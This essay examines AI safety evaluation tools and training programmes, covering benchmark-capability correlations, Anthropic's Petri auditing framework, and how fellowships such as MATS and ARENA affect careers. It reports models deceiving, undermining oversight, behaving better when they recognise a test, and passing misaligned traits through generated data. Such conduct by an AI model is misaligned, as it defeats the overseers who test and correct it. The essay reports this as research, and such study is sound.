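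Ren and colleagues concluded that safety researchers should move on from problems that larger models will solve anyway. This is sensible advice for choosing new problems, but a high correlation between benchmark scores and general ability doesn't show that a benchmark never helped. Lin, Chua and Evans point out that a good TruthfulQA score requires both knowledge and an inclination to tell the truth. If every company used the benchmark to train its models to be truthful, the remaining differences in score would mostly reflect knowledge, and the correlation would be high because the benchmark had worked. They don't claim this happened, but chat models do score well above models of similar ability without chat training.

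A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, either. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks for the same kind of ability ranked models consistently, but benchmarks for the same kind of safety didn't. The safety benchmarks aren't necessarily bad, since they may measure independent parts of the same concept, but a developer could get a different result by choosing another test with the same label. By contrast, *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) found that 37 alignment behaviours tended to correlate, possibly because it tested them all within one framework.

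Some later benchmarks were designed to remove the overlap between safety and capability scores. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures a model's honesty separately from its factual accuracy, and its honesty scores apparently don't rise with capability. The correlation between safety and capability can also depend on which models are tested. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), the correlation between capability and misalignment was −0.45 for 21 models and −0.16 after 19 newer ones were added, though the change could be due to chance. Models of similar capability from different companies differed in safety, which suggests that safety scores don't measure capability alone.

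### One model auditing another

Much of the testing software now in use lets researchers choose the tests. Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute released in 2024, is a general framework for testing language models. Researchers supply the tasks, decide how the model should attempt them, and choose a scoring method. If a test becomes too easy, they can replace it and keep using the same software.

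Anthropic's *Petri*, released in 2025, came out of the company's research on auditing agents, which are AI agents that carry out alignment audits. It runs on Inspect. A researcher starts with a seed instruction, a description in ordinary language of something to investigate. Suppose it asks whether a model will cover up a mistake at work. The audit then goes roughly as follows:

1. An auditor model invents a company and plays the employee who gives the target model its task.
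2. When the target uses a tool, such as email, the auditor makes up the result.
3. Over several turns, the auditor steers the conversation to a point where the target can either admit a mistake or hide it.
4. Another model reads the transcript, scores the target's behaviour and writes a summary.

Anthropic says this lets a researcher test an idea with only minutes of hands-on work. For the release, it ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models and found cases of deception, undermining of oversight, and cooperation with people who wanted to do harm. These cases show that a model can behave badly in an invented situation, but not how often it would do so in real use. A model that recognises the situation as invented may also behave better than usual.

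Anthropic tried to address this in Petri 3.0 with an add-on called Dish, which gives the target the same instructions and surrounding software it would have in real use. The new version also works with Bloom, another Anthropic tool, which examines a single behaviour in more depth.

Petri is part of Anthropic's routine safety work. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company has used it on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. There is less evidence of use outside Anthropic. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* mentions a collaboration with OpenAI, and AuditBench gave Petri's summaries to its investigator in 2026, with poor results. In May 2026, Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that specialises in AI evaluation. The handover should make it easier for rival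 companies to adopt Petri, though it doesn't show that they have.

### What was passed on?

Petri doesn't build on the code of the early environments. Gridworlds and Safety Gym are designed for an agent that moves around a board or a simulated room, while Petri conducts conversations, so its developers had little to reuse.

The ideas behind Gridworlds and Dish have more in common. Leike and colleagues included the absent supervisor because a capable agent might behave well during testing and differently afterwards, much as some diesel cars polluted less in emissions tests than on the road. Dish addresses a version of the same worry. But Gridworlds took the idea from earlier writing about the treacherous turn, and Anthropic had seen its own models recognise tests, so it would probably have needed something like Dish even if nobody had built Gridworlds.

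A few people also connect the projects. Owain Evans commented on drafts of Gridworlds and *Safetywashing*, and co-wrote TruthfulQA in between. Jan Leike, Gridworlds' first author, later led alignment research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. What they learned from these projects may have influenced later tests, though it would be hard to separate that from the influence of their other work.

Among these tools, the parts that lasted best were those that didn't depend on a particular generation of AI. Safety Gym's method of measuring cost separately from reward outlived its code, and the hidden score in Gridworlds still works with language models. TruthfulQA's questions became outdated sooner because they were chosen to make GPT-3 fail. Maintenance also affected how long the tools remained usable. Safety Gym's users needed someone at another institution to rebuild it after OpenAI stopped maintaining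 it, and TruthfulQA remained usable partly because its authors repaired it more than three years later.

By this standard, Inspect and Petri have good prospects, because researchers can keep changing the tests. But Petri is only about a year old, and Safety Gym was also backed by a leading AI company at that age.

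## Where did the people trained on tractable problems go?

Petri came partly out of a training programme. Anthropic lists it among the published work of its fellows, who spend four months on a safety project with a mentor from its staff. Such programmes are a good place to look for the talent that tractable research is supposed to produce, because many teach people by having them do the research, and several have tried to find out what their participants did next.

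Most alumni of the training programmes seem to have stayed in AI safety, and the usual figure is about 80%. Estimates of how many went into capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more able or more useful, range from about 1% to 10%. Most of these figures come from the programmes themselves, sometimes from surveys that many alumni didn't answer.

### Twelve weeks with a mentor

MATS, a research fellowship founded in 2021, is one of the best-known programmes. Its summer 2026 round offered 12 weeks in Berkeley, London or online, with a mentor from an organisation such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or the UK AI Security Institute. Each fellow also got a research manager, a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, and free housing and meals. About three-quarters of fellows stay on for an extension of 6 to 12 months. Fellows usually produce a paper, and by mid-2026 MATS counted more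 than 200 papers by over 500 participants.

About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 MATS places in summer 2026, according to an analysis of the programme's admissions. Language models screened and scored the applications, and about 600 people then applied to individual mentors, who ranked them. A fellow therefore usually learns to work on the kind of problem an established researcher has already chosen. For most, that is probably a tractable problem, although MATS also has tracks in theory and policy. In autumn 2026 it added tracks for biosecurity and for people who want to found organisations.

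At Anthropic, mentors propose projects and fellows choose among them. One group studied "subliminal learning". They had a model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on those numbers, and the second model developed the same preference. Misaligned behaviour can spread in the same way, even when researchers filter the data carefully, but only if both models started from the same base model. This project is good training because a newcomer can run the experiment on existing models within a few months and get a clear answer.

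ARENA is a five-week course in London. Participants learn to implement RLHF, work with TransformerLens, probes and sparse autoencoders, and write tests in Inspect, then spend the final week on their own project. ARENA added activation oracles and attribution graphs to the syllabus for its May and June 2026 course. So the tools safety researchers have built have at least one steady group of users in the people learning to do safety research.

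### Who answered the surveys?

MATS published a survey of its alumni in 2024, with 72 respondents and a response rate of 46%. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on control (preventing a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% were working on capabilities.

In a sample of 72, 1.4% is one person. The response rate implies that MATS asked about 157 people and that about 85 didn't reply. The share of those asked who were working on safety could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if none of the 85 were, to 90%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left a field have less reason to fill in a form from the programme that trained them for it.

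It is also unclear how much weight to give the 29%, because an independent researcher may have a grant and a promising project or may be looking for a job. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* gives more detail on fellows who stayed for the extension. Within five months of leaving, 61% were working full-time on safety, but only 6% of the group were at technical safety organisations. A third were doing independent research and 22% were pursuing a PhD. As of December 2024, 17% had not found work. Most had hoped to join one of the leading AI companies, and MATS found no clear case of anyone with that plan succeeding.

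MATS has since reported better results. In advertising its summer 2026 programme, it said that it had trained 446 fellows and that about 80% of alumni now worked directly in AI safety or security. In another advertisement, MATS specified that the 80% refers to alumni who graduated before 2025, so it doesn't apply to all 446 fellows. The restriction is sensible, since many recent fellows would still have been in the extension. The figure also doesn't show that retention has stayed level since 2024, when the two safety categories added up to 78%, because the earlier survey counted independent researchers separately and covered alignment and control, while the new figure includes security. MATS didn't say in the summer advertisement how many alumni it had reached.

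The results of a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, which had 123 respondents, are not reliable enough to settle the question. In the analysis of MATS data that describes the survey, the text puts the share of respondents who worked at AI safety organisations at 50% to 80% or more, but the table gives 83% to 100% for every cohort. The table also lists at least half of each cohort under "frontier lab" (a company building the most advanced models) without explaining who qualified. The survey was voluntary, and the analysis warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to take part.

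ARENA avoids missing replies by surveying everyone on the last day of the course. All 26 people who finished in June 2026 answered. Six had full-time safety jobs starting within four months, but all six had secured them before the course began. Six others were being considered for jobs, two of them because of contacts they had made during the course. Thirteen were applying or planned to, and one was aiming for a neighbouring field. Of the 29 participants at the end of the previous course, in February, four were being considered for jobs and 24 were applying or planned to.

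A complete survey taken this early mostly records intentions. Eight of ARENA's 26 participants also weren't newcomers, since they had come from safety jobs or fellowships. It would be more useful to know where the same people were a year or two later.

Anthropic's fellowship programme began in December 2024 with 10 to 15 people, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. Anthropic reported that over 80% of the first cohort produced papers and over 40% joined the company full-time. By autumn 2026, more than 200 people had taken part, over 65% had published work from their fellowship, and over 35% of those in past cohorts had joined Anthropic to work on safety.

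Both rates have fallen, but the programme has grown more than tenfold, so it has put far more people into safety jobs than it did at first. These are the firmest employment figures any of the programmes has published. But Anthropic recruits from its own programme, so they are weak evidence of how a fellow would fare elsewhere. Anthropic says it has helped many others into safety jobs at other organisations, but doesn't give a number.

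### Thirty people in the wrong part of the company

In 2025, Christopher Clay checked where 647 current participants and alumni of nine fellowships worked, using their profiles rather than a survey. Someone who has lost interest in AI safety will ignore a questionnaire but may well keep a public profile up to date.

Clay roughly estimated that about 80% worked in AI safety. About 4.5%, or some 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. He advises treating his results as a guide to direction only. He produced them quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement, rather than a formal definition, to decide who worked in safety.

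The 4.5% could overstate or understate how many went into capabilities research. Someone at OpenAI who isn't on a safety team may work on policy, while someone improving models at a smaller company wouldn't be among the 30. Several of the nine fellowships also have little to do with tractable technical problems. MATS is the largest, with 218 people, but GovAI, Talos and IAPS, which mainly teach AI policy, have 192 between them, and Tarbell trains journalists. People with a policy background may be less likely to build AI systems, so the rate for technical fellows alone may be higher.

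Clay also found that 139 of the 647 had done at least one other fellowship, and that 72 had done it after the one he was looking at. This may only mean that some people need six months of training instead of three. But in a count of people still in the field, someone on a second or third fellowship can look like a success without having found a job in it.

### How many jobs are there?

Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, listed the main criticisms of such programmes in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023) and called them real and important. One was that the programmes produce more aspiring alignment researchers than there are jobs or training places.

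The best-known estimate of the field's size is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. It puts technical AI safety research at about 600 full-time equivalents, compared with about 300 in his 2022 estimate, and non-technical work such as policy and advocacy at another 500.

He lists every organisation he can find and makes what he calls an intuitive guess at how many people at each one work on safety, based on its staff page, LinkedIn presence and publications. Then he adds up the guesses. The technical list has 70 organisations, of which 67 were still active in 2025.

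McAleese estimates growth by assuming that each organisation has always had as many staff as it has now. Google DeepMind, for example, counts as 30 safety researchers in every year since 2010. Fitting an exponential curve to these figures gives growth of 21% a year. The assumption makes the early field look too large. McAleese accepted this when a reader who had been around in 2015 told him that his figure of about 50 for that year should have been at most 30. The assumption also means that his graph rises only when somebody founds an organisation, not when existing ones hire. Both errors probably make growth look slower than it was. His totals for the field rose from 300 to 600 in three years, which implies growth of about 26% a year, although he used somewhat different methods for the two totals.

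Readers also thought the current total was too low. One noticed that McAleese's figure for 2016 had risen from under 50 in the 2022 version to over 100 in the new one. This reader argued that if McAleese keeps finding people he had missed, he is probably missing another 50% to 100% now, which would make the real number 900 to 1,200. The argument is weakened by the new assumption about staffing, which accounts for some of the increase. Only the organisations that McAleese had previously missed are evidence that he is still missing some.

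The reasons to think McAleese undercounted are stronger. He covers people at organisations known for AI safety, so he leaves out many Chinese groups, as well as academics who work on the same problems without calling it AI safety. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI estimated that it had 18 full-time-equivalent technical staff, whereas McAleese had listed 10.

MATS's figures also support this. MATS says more than 200 of its alumni work at organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research. McAleese's estimates for all technical safety staff at those seven add up to 195. MATS's figure also covers other employers, such as RAND, and some of the alumni must do policy work. Even so, either MATS alumni make up a very large share of the staff at these places, or McAleese's estimates are too low.

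Whichever total is right, the field is small compared with the number of people now training for it. According to an April 2026 review of AI safety hiring, 2,000 to 2,500 people were expected to complete research fellowships that year. If the field had 600 full-time technical posts and grew by 21% in a year, it would add about 126. Doubling the base to allow for undercounting gives about 250. Some fellows will go into universities or policy, and others will do two fellowships, but most of the rest can't get technical safety jobs unless the field grows several times faster.

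The same review found a greater shortage of experienced people than of beginners. An organisation with few senior researchers has nobody to supervise newcomers, so it hires people who can already work alone. The 80% that MATS reports is based on people who finished before 2025, when fewer others were competing for the same jobs, and it may not hold for the much larger groups that followed.

### What if half of them leave?

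Another criticism on Kidd's list was that the programmes encourage talented people who end up advancing capabilities. ARENA selects applicants partly on how likely they are to pursue safety, because the skills it teaches are useful for both safety and capabilities work. For example, any AI company would pay for the ability to train a language model with reinforcement learning.

The usual defence is that safety researchers are so scarce that a programme can still help if it loses many of its people to capabilities work. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a post from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), illustrated this with invented numbers. If the world has 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, the ratio is 10 to 1. If a programme then trains 1,000 more people and loses half of them to capabilities, the totals become 10,500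 and 1,500, and the ratio improves to 7 to 1. The commenter thought that losing half was a very pessimistic assumption.

The arithmetic is correct, and it holds much more widely than the example suggests. If the world starts with *S* safety researchers and *C* capabilities researchers, and a programme adds *s* and *c*, the ratio improves whenever

*s*/*c* > *S*/*C*

If there are 1,000 people in safety and 10,000 in capabilities to start with, the programme passes if more than 1 in 11 of its people go into safety. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* suggested a much more lopsided starting point, with perhaps 300 researchers in alignment and 100,000 in capabilities. A programme would then pass even if it sent only 1 in 300 people into safety and the other 299 into capabilities, though few people would call that a safety programme.

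A better ratio is worth having if the number of capabilities researchers determines how soon dangerous AI arrives. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10,000 of them would take ten years to build it, and that adding people speeds up the work in proportion. Without the programme, 1,000 safety researchers have ten years, or 10,000 researcher-years. If the programme trains 1,000 people and 500 of them move to capabilities, the time falls to about 9.5 years, but there are now 1,500 safety researchers, who have about 14,300 researcher-years. If 900 move instead, the time falls to about 9.2 years and 1,100 safety researchers have about 10,100 researcher-years, barely more than without the programme.

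On these assumptions, the ratio already accounts for the harm done by speeding up AI. It may overstate that harm, because AI companies also need computing power, and extra researchers sharing the same machines won't speed up progress in proportion to their number.

But the calculation treats a year of work by 1,500 people as equal to a year and a half of work by 1,000, and the two can be very different. Some research has to happen in order, with each result suggesting the next experiment. Governments also need time to pass laws, and adding safety researchers doesn't speed that up. Someone who agrees with Wentworth that interpretability needs far more time than the field has may prefer the slower world with fewer safety researchers, even though the ratio there is worse.

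A headcount also gives everyone equal weight, though a trainee who founds a leading AI company affects both safety and capabilities far more than one who joins a team of hundreds. It also leaves out how the training affects people's later work. A capabilities researcher trained in a safety programme may be more willing to change course in response to new evidence, but may also use what they learned to build more powerful systems. The ratio also includes people who would have made the same choice without the programme.

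Even if a programme improves the ratio to 7 to 1, it won't stay there without further improvement. One of McAleese's readers compared his graph with data on capabilities researchers and guessed that their number was growing by 30% to 40% a year. If it grows by 35% a year while the number of safety researchers grows by 21%, a ratio of 10 to 1 becomes about 17 to 1 in five years. This isn't an argument against the training programmes, which are part of the reason safety is growing, but they may only be slowing the fall in safety's share of researchers.

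### Eight to one

In the same discussion, a commenter from MATS gave a more direct estimate, based on a record of alumni's careers over time: eight people were in safety for every one in a capabilities role. If 80% of alumni work in safety, about 10% work in capabilities, far more than the single respondent in the 2024 survey. Alumni may move to capabilities some years after the programme, or those who move may not answer surveys. A critic who suspected that the earlier figure was too favourable was probably right.

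The same commenter guessed that a programme would break even if it produced 1 safety researcher for every 100 people who went into capabilities, and said that a threshold of 1 in 10 wasn't crazy either. By the stricter threshold, MATS would be doing 80 times better than it needs to. The thresholds are guesses, but the margin is so large that the result would hold even if either the guess or the data were considerably wrong.

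Another participant objected that many of the people on the safety side don't belong there. On this view, much current alignment work makes today's models reliable enough to deploy, companies respond by deploying more powerful ones, and the methods stop working when systems become much smarter than people. Someone doing this work would be helping capabilities while calling it safety. Safety work can be hard to separate from capabilities work. For example, Anthropic's fellows built AI agents that found vulnerabilities worth $4.6 million in blockchain contracts, to show that AI systems could now carry out such attacks at a profit. Anthropic counts this as safety research, but attackers could learn from it too.

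Reclassifying safety researchers as capabilities researchers doesn't defeat the ratio argument, however. Suppose that of 90 MATS alumni, 80 work in safety and 10 in capabilities, but only 9 of the 80 do work that would help with a much more capable system. Counting the other 71 as capabilities researchers gives a ratio of 9 to 81, which still beats 1 to 10. A critic who believes this about MATS alumni would presumably reclassify most existing safety researchers too, which would lower the threshold further. To reject the argument, the critic has to say that the ratio is the wrong measure, because the hard problem needs either years of work that adding people can't shorten or a kind of researcher these programmes don't train.

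## Would these people have come anyway, and did they learn what harder problems need?

Some alumni who stayed in safety would have worked on it without any training programme. In 2023 Coefficient Giving, which funds many of the programmes, surveyed 329 people who worked, or seemed likely to work, on global catastrophic risks, including those from AI. It asked them to name the four things that had most influenced their careers. Asya Bergal, who works on the team that ran the survey, published the main results in March 2026 in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*.

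A quarter of respondents named a university group, usually one focused on AI safety or on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. A fifth named 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, and 11% named Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing. Only 2%, or seven people, named the machine learning bootcamps run by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, and another 2% named MATS. The published list contains no machine learning paper.

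So tractable research doesn't seem to have made most of these people care about the risk. That counts against the idea that interesting problems recruit people by themselves. It matters less to Cotra's argument, which was mainly that tractable work gives people something useful to do once they join the field.

The survey has its own problems. Coefficient found its respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that recruit people into the field. Respondents also knew that the survey came from a funder of those organisations, and 60% named something that Bergal's team funded. Most answers reflect 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new. The least common entries on the list have five mentions, so a paper that four people named might not appear. Coefficient also didn't survey people who had joined the same university groups but gone into other careers, such as banking.

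### An internship at DeepMind

Bergal also asked several people how they got into their current work. Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, had read about AI risk as a teenager and belonged to Cambridge's effective altruism group, but he expected to go into finance. A call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him that he could try safety work without being certain about it. After graduating in 2020, he nearly took a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but chose a year of safety internships instead.

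He calls the first internship, on theory, "kind of useless impact wise". The second was experimental work at DeepMind. He doesn't think it was particularly impactful either, but he learned real skills and began to see safety as a career he could have. Anthropic later hired him, Chris Olah mentored him, and he found that interpretability suited him.

This roughly fits the indirect defence, since a project of little direct value helped produce an interpretability researcher. But Nanda had already passed up a finance job to do the internships, so the DeepMind internship probably did more to keep him in the field than to bring him into it. Bergal also says she partly cherry-picked the testimonies.

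Somebody gave Marius Hobbhahn a book about superintelligence in his first week at university in 2015, and he studied machine learning to prepare for safety work. MATS didn't bring him into the field, but he says that Apollo Research, which he later founded, definitely wouldn't exist without it. MATS gave him time to develop a research agenda and find his first colleagues. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient, thinks he would probably have entered the field anyway, but that a grant and a fellowship made him useful much sooner.

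Ryan Kidd, who did research at MATS before helping to run it, ranked seven influences by importance. He put his university group first and his MATS research last, although he says the research was crucial to his later work expanding the programme.

Counting trainees would leave out most of these effects. Hazell gained time, and Hobbhahn founded an organisation that employs other people. Neither effect depends on whether the person would have entered the field anyway.

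### Was it the skill or the reference?

The same 2025 survey of MATS alumni that gave unreliable employment figures also asked what had made the programme valuable. The results appear on *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned website generated in May 2026 from the programme's internal data. It isn't clear whether MATS published them. Of the 123 respondents, 32 named greater research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections, 21 a mentor's reference and 13 support from MATS staff.

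The written summary says that connections and résumés dominate and that people named skill less often, but skill was the most common answer in the table above it. The summary makes sense only if it combines résumé, connections and reference, which have 75 mentions in total.

A better résumé can get one person a job at the expense of an equally good applicant, which adds nobody to the field. Skill, by contrast, could make someone better at research, and about a quarter of respondents named it. The others may have learned a lot too, but they had less reason to mention it if they mainly wanted a job.

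### Seventeen programmes and no comparison group

The obvious way to measure a programme's effect is to compare the people it accepted with similar people it turned away. For *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, examined 17 programmes, including MATS, ARENA and Anthropic's fellowship, and found that none had published such a comparison. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. She estimates that funders have put at least $70 million into such programmes.

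Thomas-Walters points out that a placement adds to the field only if the person would not have got there otherwise and the employer would not have hired somebody equally good. None of the 17 programmes had published anything about the employers.

On the second condition, 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* argues that some jobs attract hundreds of applicants but few who have what the employer wants, and that the best candidate is often well ahead of the next. The argument is most convincing for senior posts, which organisations sometimes fail to fill, but most people leaving a first fellowship aren't candidates for those.

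80,000 Hours mostly relies on an assumption about whether people would have come anyway. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time jobs in AI safety. 80,000 Hours reasons that if the courses made each of those people around 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. With a figure of 1%, that would fall to about 10. Thomas-Walters quotes Jamie Bernardi, who used to run BlueDot's AI safety course, as saying that people take such a course because they are already interested, so its organisers will never know which of the participants' later steps it caused.

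MATS asked fellows in its winter 2023–24 round what they would have done instead. Of these, 24% said they might have done alignment research without a mentor, 13% said they might have done it with one, and 21% said they might have worked on something else at a technology company. Fellows could give several answers, so between 24% and 37% expected that they might do alignment research that winter anyway.

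In an earlier survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters thinks these are the people most likely to have entered the field without MATS, so MATS may be measuring how well it selects people rather than how much it helps them. That seems plausible, though someone willing to work unpaid still needs a mentor, and few of them could have found one as good elsewhere.

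Kidd replied to Thomas-Walters that MATS mainly exists to get talented people into safety careers faster, and doesn't need to be the reason they are hired. He cited the same survey, in which 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months and 14% said by one to six months. A larger figure, 78%, combines people who said their publication would "probably" not have happened without MATS with people who said "possibly". If speed is the aim, a programme should report how many months it saved, because a placement rate doesn't measure that.

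### How to run the missing study

Thomas-Walters proposes using the scores that programmes already give their applicants. Applicants just above the cut-off are probably very similar to those just below it, so a researcher could look up both groups 18 months later and compare how many work full-time on safety. Public profiles would often provide enough information without a survey.

MATS data suggest that its borderline applicants would make a fair comparison. According to *MATS fellow selection*, application information explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of people, depending on the round. For summer 2026, MATS put about 63 people on a waiting list.

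Suppose, with invented results, that 80% of the 63 lowest-ranked people with offers were working in safety 18 months later, compared with 60% of the 63 on the waiting list. The difference would be 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 16 points either way, which would be decent evidence of an effect. If the waiting-list figure were 70% instead, the difference would be 10 points with a margin of about 15, and it would be unclear whether MATS had helped. Most programmes are smaller than MATS, so Thomas-Walters recommends pooling their data.

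Some people whom MATS turns down join other fellowships, so the study would still partly compare MATS with those programs. It would also provide little evidence about the strongest applicants, who may gain the most from a good mentor or may have succeeded without any help.

An experiment that chose at random among good applicants would cover more of them. In the comments on Thomas-Walters's article, someone from MATS objected that advanced AI may be only a few years away and that every round of fellows counts. That is a reason not to select fellows at random, but it doesn't apply to looking up what happened to earlier applicants. Coefficient has apparently already investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing any of the investigations.

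### What does a new researcher cost?

AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme in which small teams do a project with a mentor, is the only one of the 17 to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. For Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024), Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin looked up 101 people from three past camps. Twenty-one had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but had published something since, not counting their camp project. Holton and Yagudin then excluded those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, which left eight people who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp.

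Holton and Yagudin's survey gave a wider range, from 1.6% to 17%. Four of the 24 respondents (17%) said the camp had been pivotal, but the figure falls to 1.6% if none of the other 225 or so participants would have said the same. They settled on 5% to 10%, with 70% confidence. For a camp of 100 people with a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, their middle estimates of the cost per additional researcher were between $12,000 and $30,000.

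That is cheap next to the roughly $80,000 they say it takes to fund a safety researcher for a year. But Arb had no comparison group either. People who apply to a safety camp are already interested, and some of the eight would presumably have started publishing without it. Arb didn't try to judge whether their research was any good. One of the respondents who called the camp pivotal was a co-founder of Arb.

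The Center for AI Safety built a more elaborate model in 2023. Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability on a problem as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them). For each participant, the model calculates

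research years = *s* × *a* × ∫ *h*(*t*) *r*(*t*) *p*(*t*) *d*(*t*) *q*(*t*) d*t*

Here *s* is how much the person's type of job counts compared with a scientist's, and *a* is the person's ability. The integral adds up the hours worked over a career, *h*, weighted by the relevance of the research, *r*, productivity, *p*, a discount for later work, *d*, and the chance of still being in AI, *q*. The benefit of a programme is the total with it minus the total without it.

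The Center's simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a scientist and then working for 58 years. Ignoring the discounts, each contributes 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years, so the programme produces 11.6, or 58 per million dollars. But the example assumes that without the programme all ten would have worked on something irrelevant to safety. If half of them would have done the same safety research anyway, the programme adds only 29 research years per million dollars.

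After all its adjustments, the model estimates 140 research years per million dollars for a student group at a top university, 19 for a summer course in machine learning safety, and 170 for paying an exceptionally able scientist to work on a relevant problem for a year. The Center rightly calls its assumptions "first-pass guesses". The model helps identify which facts would matter, but no one has them.

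Small changes to those guesses make a large difference. The Center values research done a year from now 20% less than research done today, so work ten years away is worth about 11% as much. At that rate, even an endless career starting today would be worth about five years of research done today, for an average scientist working on robustness. When someone compared the two assessments, one of the people behind the Arb Research report assumed that each new researcher would contribute ten years of work after discounting. To reach that figure at the Center's discount rate, a researcher would have to be much better than average or work on a more relevant problem.

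The relevance score also makes the model unhelpful in an argument with Wentworth, because a year of work on robustness counts as one full research year. A critic who thinks robustness has nothing to do with aligning a superintelligent system would score that year at zero, which would make the whole product zero for everyone who works on robustness.

### Do they move on to harder problems?

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth argues that the field keeps people who choose easy problems and loses the rest. He thinks the trouble starts with recruitment, because effective altruism clubs bring in fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates, who look at the hard problems and see no way to begin. He has tried training people and doesn't think anything can replace years of technical study. In his view, even most machine learning PhDs don't give people the general technical skill that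 a physics PhD does. He would first recruit people who can see a way to begin, since they have no reason to avoid the hard problems.

The Coefficient survey supports part of this account, because university groups were the most common influence, but it can't show how capable their members were. A later reviewer of Wentworth's post claimed that it was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. According to MATS, 48% of fellows in the winter 2023–24 round were studying for a degree, 17% had a master's as their highest qualification and 10% had a PhD. Many of these fellows may have been capable, but few could have been physics postdocs.

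One reply is that newcomers mature. Nobody expects a student to solve a field's hardest problem within a few months, and someone who starts with a small experiment may later recognise its limits. Wentworth's theory predicts that newcomers won't mature in this way, because funders keep paying for small results.

Hobbhahn did change course. During his time at MATS he decided that deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, was the biggest problem, and that nobody was designing tests for it. He founded Apollo to design them. This work is much closer to Wentworth's worry than most work on present-day systems, although Wentworth might answer that tests on today's models still avoid the difficult part.

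Nanda's career is harder to classify. His internships led him to interpretability, which Wentworth exempted from his criticism. But Google DeepMind, where Nanda now works, has since moved its interpretability team away from full reverse-engineering and towards tasks with measurable results. Wentworth could reasonably call that going back to choosing problems because they are tractable, though the team could reply that it had tried the more ambitious approach and learned from it.

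Two careers can show that such moves happen, but not how often. Nobody seems to have followed a group of trainees to see whether they moved on to harder problems. The nearest evidence is about how well people can predict who will do good work. Thomas-Walters describes a senior researcher who compared how promising 60 junior safety researchers seemed at first with how promising they seemed later. The average rating barely changed, but individual ratings commonly shifted by a point or more on a ten-point scale. The two who did best were initially rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

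This counts a little against Wentworth's plan to pick the right people by their background. It doesn't support the idea that newcomers in general mature, since the average barely changed. The ratings were also one person's opinion, which Wentworth may not share.

Some evidence suggests caution in assuming that skills transfer. MATS used to give applicants a standard coding test. *MATS fellow selection* reports that in three successive rounds, the test predicted who got in but had almost no relationship with how mentors later rated their research. Part of the reason may be that nearly everyone who got in could code well, so the remaining differences didn't matter much. Still, if a coding score predicts so little about a research project a few months later, a successful research project may predict little about someone's ability to make progress on a problem that nobody yet knows how to state.

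Training could be worthwhile even if only a few trainees manage this and Wentworth is right about all the others. The reviewer who disputed the trainees' technical background also cited Leo Gao's point that most work in any field is poor, and that a few people do good work despite bad incentives. But a defender who relies on those few trainees can't also count several hundred alumni as the return.

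### What if AI systems do the research?

These people may be useful for only a limited time. In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one reader guessed that perhaps half the people who started serious work on AI safety in the following year would never catch up with AI systems at research. The reader expected AI to outperform top human experts in 2028, and already favored spending less on the earliest stages of recruitment.

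Bergal says people often become useful quickly. She has seen many do valuable work within a year of getting involved, including some university students. If very little time were left, she would mainly doubt the value of programmes for high-school students.

MATS's aim of getting people into the field faster also makes more sense if advanced AI is close, even if all its fellows would have arrived eventually. Suppose a programme makes someone a useful researcher at the start of 2027 instead of 2028. If that person would otherwise have a 30-year career, the extra year adds about 3%. If AI systems take over safety research at the end of 2029, the person gets three useful years instead of two, an increase of 50%.

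Another commenter rejected the premise, arguing that very little of what safety people achieve comes from their research. They do more good, the commenter said, by helping others understand what is happening with AI or by building tools that help governments and companies cooperate. This is a reasonable defence of recruiting people, but it greatly weakens the case for training them on research problems. Someone who will spend their career briefing officials may need to understand reward hacking, but probably doesn't need to spend months running experiments on it. The first reader replied that newcomers who can't contribute to research will struggle to find mentors and collaborators, but conceded that this applies much less to policy and communications work.

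People trained on tractable problems may be especially easy for AI to replace. The features that make a problem tractable, such as a measurable result, also make it easy to hand over to AI. In AuditBench, an AI agent carried out more than 11,000 investigations of other models, which is more than any human team could do. The agent wasn't very good at them, but a better one could use the same set-up.

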